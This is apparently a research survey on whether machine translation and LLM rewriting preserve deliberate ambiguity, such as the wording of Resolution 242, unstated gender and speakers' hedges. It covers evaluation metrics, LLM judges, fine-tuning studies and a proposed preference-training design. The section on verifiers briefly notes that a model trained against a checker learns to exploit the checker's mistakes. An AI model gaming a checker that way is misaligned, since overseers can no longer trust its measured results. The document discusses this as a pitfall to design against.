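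In another 2026 study, Jiang, Lv and Zhang examined English translations of remarks by Chinese government spokespeople. *Distinguishing Translations by Human, NMT, and ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier preprint on a similar question, explains that such remarks are useful to study because they mix features of speech and formal documents. Jiang and colleagues measured 121 linguistic features in translations by ChatGPT, Google Translate and institutional translators. A classifier could tell ChatGPT's translations from the other two sets. ChatGPT's were simpler, more informal and more interactive than both, and expressed more attitude and evaluation than the human translations. Overall, ChatGPT's style was closer to Google Translate's than to the institutional translators'.

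More evaluative wording could make a guarded statement sound like praise or blame. But the study compares features across whole collections of text, so it can't show whether a particular phrase that was open in Chinese stayed open in English.

Other studies measure general translation quality. Lerner and Yvon (2025), in *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, compared translations of European Parliament speeches in 21 languages and found that models translated the majority parties of left, centre and right better than outsider parties. *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation* tested ChatGPT on the Chinese government's 2023 work report. Three experienced translators rated the English as moderately good, although its automatic scores for overlap with a reference translation were only 0.31 to 0.37. Low scores like these don't show whether the differences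 in wording matter politically.

The World Health Organization came closer to that question when it tested Wordly, a commercial AI interpreting service. In WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025), graders scored each segment and noted anything that might embarrass the speaker or have "political or diplomatic fallout". A grader who knew the background to a phrase could therefore have flagged a lost ambiguity. But in one part of the test, people who knew no Chinese judged the translation of a Chinese speech only on whether it was comprehensible, so removing an ambiguity could only improve their rating.

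None of these studies directly tests whether a model preserves deliberate ambiguity. A direct test would need clauses whose drafting history shows what the negotiators left out and why. Resolution 242 would be a poor choice, because a model has probably seen the official French many times and could reproduce it from memory. It would be better to use new clauses and have readers from each side check whether the translation still allows the interpretation they agreed to.

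### When a clearer translation is a different agreement

Suppose an assistant summarizes Resolution 242 for a briefing as "Israel must withdraw from the territories it occupied in 1967." This adds "the", replaces "should" with "must", and leaves out the boundaries that were the other half of the bargain, though many readers would accept it as accurate. It is close to the text that India wanted and the Council could not pass. "Israel should withdraw from some of the territories" would misstate the agreement in the other direction. The members agreed to wording that left the extent of withdrawal open, so a summary that settles it describes an agreement they never made.

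The usual remedies for unclear wording, asking the speaker and reading more context, do not help here. When a colleague promises that "we'll get back to the client", the team can ask who "we" is, but Eban and the Indian delegate would have sincerely given opposite answers about "territories". Extra context can even mislead a model. If it read the speeches of 22 November to interpret the clause, it would find more delegates demanding full withdrawal than denying it, and might translate the clause as requiring full withdrawal, even though those delegates had voted for a text without the words they wanted.

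Open wording also has drawbacks, which remain when a translator preserves it. Syria's delegate complained before the vote that the clause had no time limit and no method for ensuring withdrawal, and that the Palestinians, whose future was at stake, were absent. Lynk argues that the ambiguity has let Israel claim compliance while keeping the land it valued most. But he doubts that clearer wording would have been enough, because Israel also evaded or defied later, explicit resolutions. These are reasons for governments to negotiate a better text, or for a lawyer to argue openly for one reading, but they don't entitle a translator to choose that reading without telling anyone.

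When the target language forces a choice of meaning, the translator can put the original phrase beside the translation. France eventually asked for something similar. According to Rosenne, its delegate insisted in November 1970 that the General Assembly quote the withdrawal clause in each language exactly as the Council had adopted it, "in order to avoid reviving an old quarrel".

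## Measuring whether vagueness survived

The dispute over the French text of Resolution 242 was about one short word, *des*. The usual automatic scores for translations average over every word, so changing one barely affects the score, even when the change settles something the author left open. Many scores also compare the output with a human translation, and the human translator may already have settled the same point.

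### Why general quality scores miss the change

BLEU, a long-established score, compares a system's output with a reference, normally a human translation, by counting shared sequences of one to four words:

BLEU = *b* · (*p*₁ · *p*₂ · *p*₃ · *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *pₙ* is the share of the output's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and *b* lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference.

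The official Italian translation of "Pensioners are in favour of strengthening criminal law" is *I pensionati sono favorevoli a un rafforzamento del diritto penale*. The table gives BLEU scores out of 100 for five translations that differ only in how they begin. In one column, the reference is the official version, and in the other it is the neutral version with *Le persone pensionate*.

| Translation begins | Meaning | Official reference | Neutral reference |
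|---|---|---|---|
| *I pensionati sono favorevoli* | pensioners (masculine) are in favour | 100 | 69 |
| *Le pensionate sono favorevoli* | women pensioners are in favour | 76 | 82 |
| *Le persone pensionate sono favorevoli* | pensioned people are in favour | 68 | 100 |
| *Chi percepisce una pensione è favorevole* | those receiving a pension are in favour | 42 | 42 |
| *I pensionati sono contrari* | pensioners (masculine) are against | 66 | 49 |

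Against the official reference, *Le persone pensionate* scores lower than a sentence about women only, and just two points higher than a sentence with the opposite meaning. Switching to a neutral reference raises the score of the neutral translation that matches it, but the other neutral translation still comes last.

Real test data show the same problem. *Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (2023), which introduced the GeNTE test set, found that 97.2% of the Italian references collected from Europarl were gendered. The researchers took translations from DeepL and Amazon Translate, edited them to be neutral, and scored each against a gendered and a neutral reference. BLEU was higher with the neutral reference for only about 52% of the sentences, which is close to chance.

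BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so it counts synonyms as near matches. That is usually an advantage, but it also counts a neutral phrase and its gendered equivalent as near matches. In the same experiment, BERTScore and two similar scores, COMET and BLEURT, were slightly higher when the researchers compared the neutral translations with the gendered reference. Yim's two sets of GPT-4o translations also had almost the same BERTScore, although one used Lane's name far more often. This is because replacing "her" with "Lane" changes only one word in a sentence, and BERTScore is tolerant of such substitutions.

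Some newer metrics score a translation without a reference, using either a model trained to predict human ratings from the source and translation alone or a prompted LLM. *Watching the Watchers* (Zaranis, Attanasio et al., 2024) tested 11 of these metrics on professional translations. When the English left gender open, most metrics scored masculine translations above feminine ones and gendered translations above neutral ones. Developers use such scores to filter training data. At a typical cutoff, one metric kept 75% of the masculine Italian translations but only 63% of the equally good feminine ones.

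*FairQE* reports similar results for five metrics, some of them newer. The average score of neutral translations, divided by that of gendered ones, ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 across German, Spanish and Italian. A ratio above 1 would mean that a metric favoured neutral translations. *FairQE* tries to correct this by writing masculine, feminine and neutral versions of each translation and measuring how much an existing metric's score varies among them. The more the score varies, the more weight it gives to a separate LLM's judgement. In the best configuration, this raised the ratio to between 0.988 and 0.995, so even the corrected metric did not favour neutral translations.

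### Scoring open and stated sources separately

A sound test uses pairs of source texts that differ only in whether they state a detail. WinoMT, a standard test set for gender in translation, includes "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair" and the same sentence with "she" or "he". A difference between the translations is probably due to the pronoun.

Suppose three invented systems each translate 100 open sentences and their 100 stated partners:

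| System | Open items kept open | Stated items translated correctly | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always resolves | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Always vague | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Discriminates | 80 | 90 | 85% |

A system that is always vague would rank first on a test with only items where the speaker left the meaning open, even though it would remove the reference to women from "we women are those who suffer most in war zones".

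The overall percentage works here because the halves are equal. With 180 open items and 20 stated ones, the always-vague system would get 90% right and the discriminating system only 81%. A safer summary is

*D* = *P* + *K* − 1

where *P* is the share of open items kept open and *K* is the share of stated items translated correctly. *D* is 0 for the two systems that treat every sentence alike and 0.7 for the one that discriminates. A system that neutralizes a random 60% of all sentences also gets 0, since *P* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.4. If every gendered translation of a stated item has the right gender, *D* equals the gender-neutral response of Dawkins and colleagues.

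With 100 items, a measured rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points, so small differences between systems may be due to chance.

The test should also record how each item failed. A detail the speaker stated can become vague or be replaced by a wrong one, and a reader may be able to recover from the vagueness but not from the wrong detail. Word lists are poorly suited to recording this difference. A common measure, used in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2024), calculates accuracy only from the expected gendered words that appear in the output. A neutral paraphrase contains none of them, so it counts as neither right nor wrong.

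Matched pairs tend to be artificial. *Explaining GAND* (Hackenbuchner, Degraeuwe and colleagues, 2026) offers a collection of naturally occurring English sentences that leave gender open. Writing a second version of each sentence that states the gender would allow a controlled comparison that starts from natural language.

### Sampling many translations

A single output doesn't show whether a system would produce a different one on another try. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, therefore sampled 128 translations of each source. They reasoned that an unbiased system's translations should vary more when the source leaves gender open than when it specifies gender.

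One way to measure this is semantic entropy. A program puts two translations in the same group if each implies the other, which a masculine and a feminine version do not. The entropy is then

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) · log₂ *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of translations in group *c*. If all 128 translations make the mechanic a man, *H* is 0. If half make the mechanic a man and half a woman, and nothing else differs, *H* is 1.

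In Spanish, OPUS-MT, an open translation system, varied the mechanic's gender more when the English specified it than when it didn't, the opposite of what the researchers wanted. When the English had "she", 43 of the 128 translations used a feminine noun, and when it had "they", none did. If all the other translations were masculine, the entropy of the mechanic's gender is 0.92 for "she" and 0 for "they".

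For their main results, the researchers replaced the groups with a graded measure of similarity, which also registers gendered verbs and adjectives. In one Russian example, the noun for "courier" was always masculine but the verb "thanked" was sometimes feminine. Counting only nouns gave an entropy of 0, while the graded measure gave 0.65. They then compared the two kinds of source:

Δ*H* = (*H*(stated) − *H*(open)) / average of the two

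A negative value means that the system varied more when gender was open, as it should. These values follow from the study's average entropies on WinoMT:

| System | Spanish | French | Ukrainian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 0.09 | 0.22 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| M2M100 | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Tower+ 9B | −0.09 | −0.24 | −0.16 | −0.14 |

The study prints larger gaps for Tower+, up to −0.74, but these are the plain differences, not divided by the average.

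Good translation did not guarantee appropriate uncertainty. OPUS-MT and M2M100 translated better into Spanish and French than into Ukrainian and Russian, yet their uncertainty varied in the right direction only for Ukrainian and Russian. Tower+, the most accurate system, got the direction right in all four languages. Accuracy and appropriate uncertainty may therefore still be related, but three systems are too few to tell, and the languages differ in how they mark gender. Within a single system, the sentences translated best tended to show less bias.

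High entropy does not mean that any one translation is vague. Consider three systems translating "a friend" into Italian 128 times:

| Output | Entropy | Does a reader learn a gender? |
|---|---|---|
| *un amico* every time | 0 | yes |
| *un amico* 64 times, *un'amica* 64 times | 1 | yes |
| *una persona amica* every time | 0 | no |

The entropy method gives the best result to the system that guesses at random, and it does not distinguish the neutral system from the masculine default. A user normally receives one translation, and both the random guesser and the masculine default state a gender in it. *Assumed Identities* (2025) also compares the genders that systems assign to occupations across many Greek and French outputs with stereotypes and real workforce figures. That can show whether the guesses are skewed, but not whether a system could have avoided guessing. A simple improvement to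 the entropy method would be to sort the sampled translations into masculine, feminine and neutral and report the neutral share alongside the entropy.

### Asking readers what they can infer

The most direct test is to give people the output and ask what they learned from it. Researchers have long tested machine translation with reading comprehension questions. According to *Exploring Gap Filling as a Cheaper Alternative to Reading Comprehension Questionnaires* (2018), one group normally reads the machine translation and another reads a professional one. The method is expensive and can give odd results. In one study, people who read a machine translation answered more questions correctly than people who read a human translation, but felt less confident.

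Language models can now write and answer the questions. In *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025), a model writes questions that the source answers. It then answers them once from the source and once from the translation, after a second system has translated it back into English. Different answers suggest a mistake. The prompts in *Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (2025) likewise require each answer to be a key phrase or idea from the original passage.

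Questions that the source answers can reveal a missing detail but not an added one, unless the addition changes the answer to one of them. A test of vagueness also needs questions that the source doesn't answer, such as "Is the friend a man or a woman?", with "the text doesn't say" as an option. The source should answer half of the test's questions, so that a reader who always picks "the text doesn't say" gets that half wrong.

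Translating back into English is also risky here because it can hide details the translation added. The Italian *un amico* means a male friend but comes back as "a friend", so the added gender is lost before anyone asks about it. Ki and colleagues expect back-translation to add errors more often than it hides them, which is reasonable for most mistakes but not for this kind. Using readers of the target language, or a model that reads it directly, would avoid the problem.

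Readers of the original should answer the same questions, because people guess even when the text doesn't say. If 10 of 50 English readers think the friend is a man, and 45 of 50 Italian readers of *un amico* do, the translation has raised the share from 20% to 90%. Asking readers "Does the writer seem to be avoiding anything?" would also show whether *una persona amica* draws attention to the friend's unstated gender.

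Readers should answer questions about one version before seeing another, since the feminine *un'amica* in one would influence how they read the other. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), 15 avid readers first read whole excerpts and then, after a day's break, compared the same excerpts passage by passage. A vagueness study could use the same order, asking questions after the first reading to learn what an ordinary reader takes away, then using the close comparison to find which words were responsible.

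### What LLM judges can and cannot do

Hiring people to read thousands of outputs costs too much, so researchers often use LLM judges. The weaknesses of these judges matter most when they are prompted to rate general quality. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, gave lower marks to answers containing phrases that express confidence or doubt, and penalized doubt more. A developer who uses such a judge to select paraphrases may discard the ones that kept the speaker's hedges.

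General scores are also coarse. When Zaranis and colleagues prompted LLMs to rate translations, most scores were 85, 90, 95 or 100. Where the preceding sentence revealed the person's gender, GPT-4o gave translations with the right and wrong gender the same score 38% of the time, and the much smaller Mistral 7B did so 85% of the time. LLM judges are inconsistent too. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response from the same judge and found that at least one in five differed from the most common rating.

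A judge works better when it is asked a narrower question. The mGeNTE judge, which only had to label gender, was correct about 92% of the time. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025), a study of Polish, the judge was asked a broader question about inclusive language, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with a human evaluator's.

Even a good judge distorts the results in a predictable way. Suppose a judge mislabels 8% of neutral translations and 8% of gendered ones. A system that keeps gender open 10% of the time will appear to do so 16% of the time, and a system that does so 80% of the time will appear to manage only 75%. If the error rates are known, the correction is simple:

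true rate = (measured rate − 0.08) / 0.84

Researchers therefore need a human-labelled sample large enough to estimate both error rates. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), for example, used LLM judges on 3,000 items and checked them against 500 author-labelled items. For a two-sided test, the sample should include both open and stated sources. It should also include translations from every system under comparison, because a judge may miss the neutral wording that one system tends to use.

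### Items on which people disagree

In the study by Belem and colleagues, the readers who compared certainty agreed only weakly. Carelessness can cause low agreement, but so can sentences that support more than one reading. Researchers usually take the majority answer as correct and discard the rest.

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show that forcing raters to choose between "yes" and "no" loses information. An even split can mean that half the raters firmly believe each answer, or that everyone finds both reasonable and picks one at random. They recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, and keeping the full spread of answers. In their experiment with five commercial LLMs rating toxic comments, the usual approach selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

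When a speaker is deliberately vague, it often matters if even a minority of readers can work out what was withheld. If three of ten readers can identify a journalist's source from a summary, the source is in danger, yet under a majority vote the item would count as a success. Scoring it as 30% exposed is better.

With an agreement such as Resolution 242, a good translation may leave readers from the two sides disagreeing about what it means. If they disagreed about the original but agree about the translation, the translation has probably settled a question that the original left open. A garbled sentence can also divide readers, so the test needs to compare each group's answers about the original with its answers about the translation.

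### Tests for identity and commitment

Gender has several test sets of this kind, but identity and commitment have almost none. A test for meeting notes could use three versions of the same discussion:

| Version | Identity | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Open | "Someone should look at this." | Tom: "I might be able to draft something." |
| Stated | Priya: "I'll look at this." | Tom: "I'll send a draft by Friday." |
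| Known privately | The open remark, plus a private message in which Priya tells the assistant she may volunteer | The open remark, plus Tom's private note that he has kept Thursday free |

In the open version, the notes should leave the task unassigned and Tom's offer tentative. In the stated version, they should name Priya and record Tom's deadline. The private version tests whether the assistant withholds a plausible name or date that it has no permission to share with the team. Each discussion should also mention Priya elsewhere, so that a system that tends to guess who will do the task has an obvious candidate.

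Running the same discussions with different templates would help show how often the model invents task owners on its own and how often it does so because the template requires one. If the invented owners disappear once the owner column allows "unassigned", the template was largely the cause. The artificial meetings of Porada and colleagues already have known participants and tasks, so adding some tasks that nobody accepts would be an easy way to start.

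When the aim is to keep someone anonymous, counting how many people still fit the description is a better test than checking for names. Suppose a source is described as an official who attended Tuesday's meeting, and two of the six officials there were women. Adding "she" cuts the number of possible sources from six to two. A summary that said only "a person" would do best on this measure, so the test should also check that readers still know the source was at the meeting.

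Whether notes preserve a speaker's level of commitment can be tested by asking readers about a later event, such as "Tom has sent nothing by Friday. Has he broken a promise?" One group answers from the transcript and another from the notes. If Tom left the matter open, and few readers of the transcript say yes but most readers of the notes do, the notes contain a promise he didn't make. If Tom did promise a draft by Friday, readers of the notes should still say yes.

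## Training models to keep what the source leaves open

Gender-neutral example translations in a prompt help a model leave gender open, but a prompt has room for only a few. Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on examples of one task, can use thousands. After fine-tuning, one small model left pronouns open almost every time. But fine-tuning on ordinary translations can make a model worse at following a user's instructions about gender.

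### A small model that learned to write "one"

*Translate With Care* (Zahraei and Emami, 2025) studies translation into English from six languages without gendered pronouns: Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Its dataset has 3,950 short scenarios. GPT-4 wrote 3,436 of them in English, and people checked its work. Four annotators wrote the other 514. Google Translate translated the scenarios into the six languages, and the annotators corrected the translations.

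Each scenario mentions a man and a woman, then uses a pronoun for one of them. In about 60% of the scenarios, nothing shows which one. The Turkish *Sally ve Adam rakip. O daha hızlı koşuyor* means that Sally and Adam are rivals and one of them runs faster. Using "he" in English would specify the runner's gender and also identify the runner as Adam, the only man. The dataset's answer is "One runs faster." In the other scenarios, the context makes it clear who the pronoun refers to. If Isabella loves sports, Ali loves music, and one of them wants to be a professional athlete, the right pronoun is "she".

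The researchers fine-tuned mBART-50, an open translation model from 2020, on 1,810 scenarios in Turkish, Persian and Indonesian, which they expanded to 5,430 by varying word order and punctuation. They fine-tuned a second version on Indonesian alone. The 1,914 test scenarios included Estonian and Azerbaijani, which neither version was fine-tuned on. They also included pairs such as "the Duke and Duchess", whereas the fine-tuning data had only personal names. The table shows how often each system chose the right pronoun, averaged over the six languages.

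| System | Pronoun left open | Pronoun settled by context | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBART-50 before fine-tuning | 0.6% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| mBART-50, three languages | 92.9% | 79.3% | 87.6% |
| mBART-50, Indonesian only | 82.5% | 71.6% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4 | 2.4% | 87.6% | 35.4% |
| Google Translate | 0.7% | 57.6% | 22.8% |

The training data contained both kinds of scenario, so the model could not succeed by writing "one" everywhere. It improved on both kinds. The measure *D* from the previous section is 0 for a system that treats every sentence alike. The three-language version scores 0.72 on *D*, and GPT-4 scores −0.10.

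The comparison favors the fine-tuned model, because the scoring accepts only "one" for an open pronoun and nobody had told GPT-4 to use it. GPT-4 wrote "they" for about 13% of the open pronouns. Counting those as correct would raise its score to only about 16%, and many readers would take "They run faster" to mean both rivals. But the test used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and didn't instruct it to avoid gender, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model could do if asked.

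"One" also works only because each scenario has two people to choose between. "One is a doctor" would be a wrong translation of the Turkish *o bir doktor*, and the test has no sentences like it. The model may have learned a formula for pairs of people rather than a general habit of leaving gender open. Its scores on COMET, an automatic measure of general translation quality, also fell slightly in all six languages.

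### Polish models that learned to name both genders

*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* addresses Polish, a harder case because the language marks gender on nouns, adjectives and many verbs. The paper introduces the Inclusive Polish Instruction Set (IPIS), in which annotators rewrote masculine-default texts in inclusive Polish. Nearly 78% of the changes name both genders, as in *szli i szły* ("they walked", in the masculine and then the feminine form). The rest use feminine forms or neutral wording such as *kadra* ("staff"). IPIS therefore mostly teaches models to mention women alongside men. When a text refers to one person of unstated gender, a double form leaves the gender open but draws attention to it.

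In the first of the set's two tasks, a model rewrites a Polish text inclusively but must keep masculine nouns that refer specifically to men. The Polish model Bielik-11B could hardly do this before tuning. After training on 23,532 examples, it made 65% of the changes the annotators wanted, and 73% of the changes it made were right.

The second task is translation. The researchers had only 1,728 human-written training pairs for it, mostly from European legal acts. They later tuned the model on a larger set that paired the inclusive Polish texts with machine-translated English. The table gives BLEU scores on the human-written test, without extra guidelines in the prompt.

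| Bielik-11B | Polish to English | English to Polish |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 47.6 | 41.5 |
| No tuning, examples in the prompt | 50.0 | 38.6 |
| Tuned on the human-written pairs | 55.2 | 34.3 |
| Tuned on the larger set | 57.3 | 34.3 |

Tuning helped translation from Polish into English, the easier direction, but hurt translation from English into Polish, the direction that matters here, because English leaves gender open and Polish usually requires it. The reference translations were in inclusive Polish, so successful tuning should have brought the output closer to them, although BLEU can penalize a good translation for choosing a different inclusive form. On a test drawn from the larger set, the model tuned on that set scored 46.6 into Polish and the model tuned on the human-written pairs scored 21.2, but the researchers give no score for the untuned model on that test.

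They conclude that tuning for inclusive language need not reduce translation quality, partly because ratings of inclusiveness had little relation to BLEU scores. But that shows that a poor translation can still be inclusive, not that tuning preserves quality. The proofreading results are more promising and suggest translating first, then having a second model revise the gendered words.

### How ordinary translation training weakens control

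A user who wants to keep a friend's gender open can say so in the prompt, but this helps only if the model follows the instruction. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model still follows such instructions after training on ordinary translations. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on a million Arabic–English sentence pairs and another on a million Spanish–English pairs.

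For the gender test, the table shows how often the model trained on Arabic complied with a request to use feminine forms when translating a sentence about a man, or masculine forms when translating one about a woman. The models in the last two rows were also trained on 800 general instructions and 1,600 examples of translations with a requested gender or level of formality.

| Training | Into Arabic | Into German |
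|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| Ordinary translations only | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| With the extra examples, prompts worded as in the test | 69.4% | 79.9% |
| With the extra examples, prompts worded differently | 20.2% | 37.3% |

Meanwhile, the model's translations between Arabic and English improved, so a developer who looked only at translation quality would have considered the training a success. The decline was larger in German than in Arabic, although the ordinary translations contained no German.

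The extra examples restored control only when their prompts matched the test prompt. When the wording differed, the Arabic result was no better than after ordinary training, so the model had partly memorized the prompt. Training with examples of one feature also did not preserve control of another. A Spanish model trained with extra gender examples still lost control of formality.

The researchers tried ten other ways of limiting the damage. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to the parameters that matter most for earlier tasks, protected general abilities best. It cut the Spanish model's drop on general benchmarks from 11.0 points to 1.7, but the model followed gender instructions only 18% of the time, about as often as with ordinary training. Scholz and colleagues suspect that translation training keeps changing the parameters that control how the model translates, though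 they did not measure this.

Scholz and colleagues tested requests for a particular gender but did not test gender-neutral translation. Their instructions contradicted the English, so a model that "failed" may have kept the gender the source stated. If specialized translation models also fail to follow instructions to stay neutral, a user might ask one to keep a friend's gender open and still get the masculine *un amico*.

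### Better use of context, with or without the masculine default

Translation training can also make a model rely more on clues in the text. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) followed one family of models through its training, testing them on translating English sentences about people's jobs into Italian. A model scored a point when it correctly translated both sentences in a pair that differed only in "he" or "she". The researchers then replaced the pronoun with "they" and counted how often the model used the masculine.

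The general model, Llama 2, got 13.1% of the pairs right and used the masculine for 85.3% of the people whose gender the source left open. Further training on large amounts of multilingual text and translations changed almost nothing. The next stage, instruction tuning on translation tasks, produced TowerInstruct, which got 36.7% of the pairs right and used the masculine for 75.2% of those people. The type of training seems to have mattered more than the amount of translated text.

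A later study by the same team, *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT*, complicates this. It compares two general models with three translation models built on them, in Italian, Spanish, French and German. The ranges below cover the four languages.

| Model | Built on | Pairs translated correctly | Masculine when gender is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | – | 13–20% | 81–87% |
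| TowerInstruct | Llama 2 | 33–47% | 73–78% |
| Gemma 2 | – | 10–24% | 84–87% |
| GemmaX2 | Gemma 2 | 43–72% | 69–78% |
| TowerPlus | Gemma 2 | 64–87% | 89–93% |

All three translation models used context better than the models they came from. The masculine default weakened in two of them but grew stronger in TowerPlus, so a developer can't assume that better use of context comes with a weaker masculine default.

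The researchers also tested how the models use the clue by switching off attention heads (components that pass information between words) that responded strongly to "he" or "she". In TowerInstruct, switching off 4 of 1,024 heads turned 74% of the correct feminine Italian translations masculine, but only 10% of the correct masculine ones feminine. Switching off random heads had little effect. TowerPlus was less affected: with 7 of its 672 heads switched off, the figures were 27% and under 1%.

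This suggests that the models default to the masculine and that "she" prompts a correction. An English sentence with no such clue would prompt none, which would explain why a model can get much better at reading context and still write *un amico* for "a friend". Neither study measures neutral translation. The figures for the masculine default exclude every translation in which the software detected no gender, so they wouldn't show if a model had learned to write *una persona amica*.

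### Does preference training favour confident wording?

After the first stages of training, developers usually have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. If the raters prefer answers that sound sure, the model will learn to hedge less.

There is some evidence that human raters prefer answers that sound certain. Belem and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues that compared how models answered questions at different stages of training. The models began to favor words that strengthen certainty after training on human feedback. Human raters had marked down expressions of uncertainty, and the reward models, which predict what people will prefer, also gave them lower scores. Using LLM judges as raters may not help, since the judges in the earlier test of expressions of uncertainty also marked down answers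 that expressed doubt.

That makes preference training a plausible but unproven cause of the firmer paraphrases and summaries. A model could be too sure of its own answers and still keep a radiologist's "may" when rewriting a report, because there it has to convey the radiologist's confidence rather than its own. The rewriting results are also less uniform than this explanation would suggest. When GPT-5.4 wrote news about scientific findings, it lowered their certainty twice as often as it raised it. Differences between developers' preference data might explain some of that variation, but so might writing habits the models learned earlier from news stories and medical reports.

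To test directly whether preference data makes a model's rewrites firmer, researchers could save copies of the model just before and just after preference training and have each copy rewrite the same hedged sentences. They would then repeat the training with data in which the preferred and rejected answers hedge equally often. If rewrites became firmer after the original training but not after the balanced version, the preference data would be the likely cause.

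### A training design that penalizes both errors

The same kind of training could also teach a model to keep hedges and to leave out other details the source withholds. Belem and colleagues suggest training on preferences or rewards that penalize changes in certainty, and using a second model to check rewrites, but they tested neither. The design below extends those ideas to gender. Zahraei and Emami's results support training on sources that leave gender open together with sources that state it. The preference pairs, the checker and the way of combining them are proposals.

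#### Matched pairs

The developer first writes source sentences that differ only in whether they state a detail, then pairs each one with a good translation and a bad one. In this example, the two translations differ only in the words shown.

| English source | Preferred Italian | Rejected Italian | Error penalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend may be able to help; **they** will try to call. | *Una persona amica potrebbe…* | *Un amico potrebbe…* | resolving gender |
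| A friend may be able to help; **she** will try to call. | *Un'amica potrebbe…* | *Una persona amica potrebbe…* | over-neutralizing gender |
| A friend **may** be able to help. | *Una persona amica potrebbe essere d'aiuto* | *Una persona amica sarà d'aiuto* ("will be of help") | resolving certainty |
| A friend **will** help. | *Una persona amica sarà d'aiuto* | *Una persona amica potrebbe essere d'aiuto* | over-neutralizing certainty |

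*Una persona amica potrebbe…* is the right answer in only two of the four rows. Since no wording is always right, the model has to use the source to choose. The developer should also include cases where a private email gives the friend's gender but the message doesn't, and mark the neutral translation as preferred. Otherwise, training a model to use context could teach it to reveal anything the context contains.

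#### Learning from the pairs

One common method for learning from such pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) applies it to gender alignment, and *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) applies it to general translation quality. For a preferred output *y*⁺ and a rejected output *y*⁻, the loss is

*L* = −log *σ*( *β* · [ log(*π*(*y*⁺)/*π*₀(*y*⁺)) − log(*π*(*y*⁻)/*π*₀(*y*⁻)) ] )

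Here *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model assigns to output *y* for this source, and *π*₀(*y*) is the probability from a copy of the model frozen before training. The function *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a constant that affects how far the model moves from its starting point. The loss falls when the probability of the preferred output, relative to that of the rejected one, is higher in the model than in the frozen copy.

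#### Why a one-sided reward teaches blanket vagueness

Suppose the developer penalizes only the first error, taking away a point whenever the output adds a detail that the source left open. The invented systems from the previous section show the result. One always states a gender, one never does, and one keeps 80% of open sources open and translates 90% of stated sources correctly. If half the sources are open, their average scores are:

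| System | Penalty for resolving only | Penalty for both errors |
|---|---|---|
| Always resolves | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Always vague | 0 | −0.50 |
| Discriminates | −0.10 | −0.15 |

The system that is always vague gets a perfect score under the one-sided penalty, so training would push the model toward always being vague. Preference data with only the first and third rows of the matched pairs would have the same effect.

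Penalizing both errors fixes this only if the training data contain enough of each kind of source. If 90% of the sources were open, the always-vague system would again score best, as in the previous section's example.

The same reasoning applies to each sentence. Let *p* be the model's estimate of the probability that the source leaves a detail open, *r* the penalty for resolving it, and *v* the penalty for being vague about a stated detail. Stating the detail costs *p* · *r* on average, and leaving it out costs (1 − *p*) · *v*. Leaving it out is therefore better when

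*p* > *v* / (*v* + *r*)

With equal penalties, the model should be vague when it thinks the source is more than 50% likely to be open. If revealing a withheld detail is four times as bad as dropping a stated one, that threshold falls to 20%. A one-sided reward sets *v* to 0, so the threshold is 0 and the model should be vague whenever it thinks there is any chance the source is open.

The reward also has to measure how natural the output sounds and how well it preserves the rest of the meaning. Otherwise, the model may learn to reuse one clumsy wording that always avoids the penalty.

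#### A checker that reads the source

Preference pairs cover only the examples someone has written. To score new outputs, the developer needs a verifier, a second model that compares each output with its source. It should check one detail at a time by answering two questions, such as "Does the English source state the friend's gender?" and "Does the Italian translation state it?" The output has resolved the detail if only the Italian states it, and has over-neutralized if only the English does. If both state it, the verifier also has to check that the genders match.

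A verifier that sees only the output can't do this, because *una persona amica* may be right or wrong.

Training against a verifier also rewards the model for exploiting the verifier's mistakes. If the verifier wrongly accepts masculine plurals such as *i pensionati* as neutral, the model can learn to use them more often. The final test therefore needs a different judge, whose decisions have been checked against those of human readers.

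#### Choosing among several outputs

The verifier can also rerank translations after training. The model writes several translations, the verifier checks each one, and the user gets the best one that passes. Reranking requires no change to the model, so a developer could try it first, but it works only if the model sometimes produces a good translation.

Suppose that when a source sentence leaves gender unspecified, a model's translation does the same 10% of the time. If the model makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one leaves gender unspecified is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. With 32 attempts, it is 97%.

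The verifier also has to recognize the neutral one. If it makes mistakes on 8% of neutral translations and 8% of gendered ones, as in the earlier example of an imperfect judge, the share of accepted translations that are really neutral is

(0.10 × 0.92) / (0.10 × 0.92 + 0.90 × 0.08) = 56%

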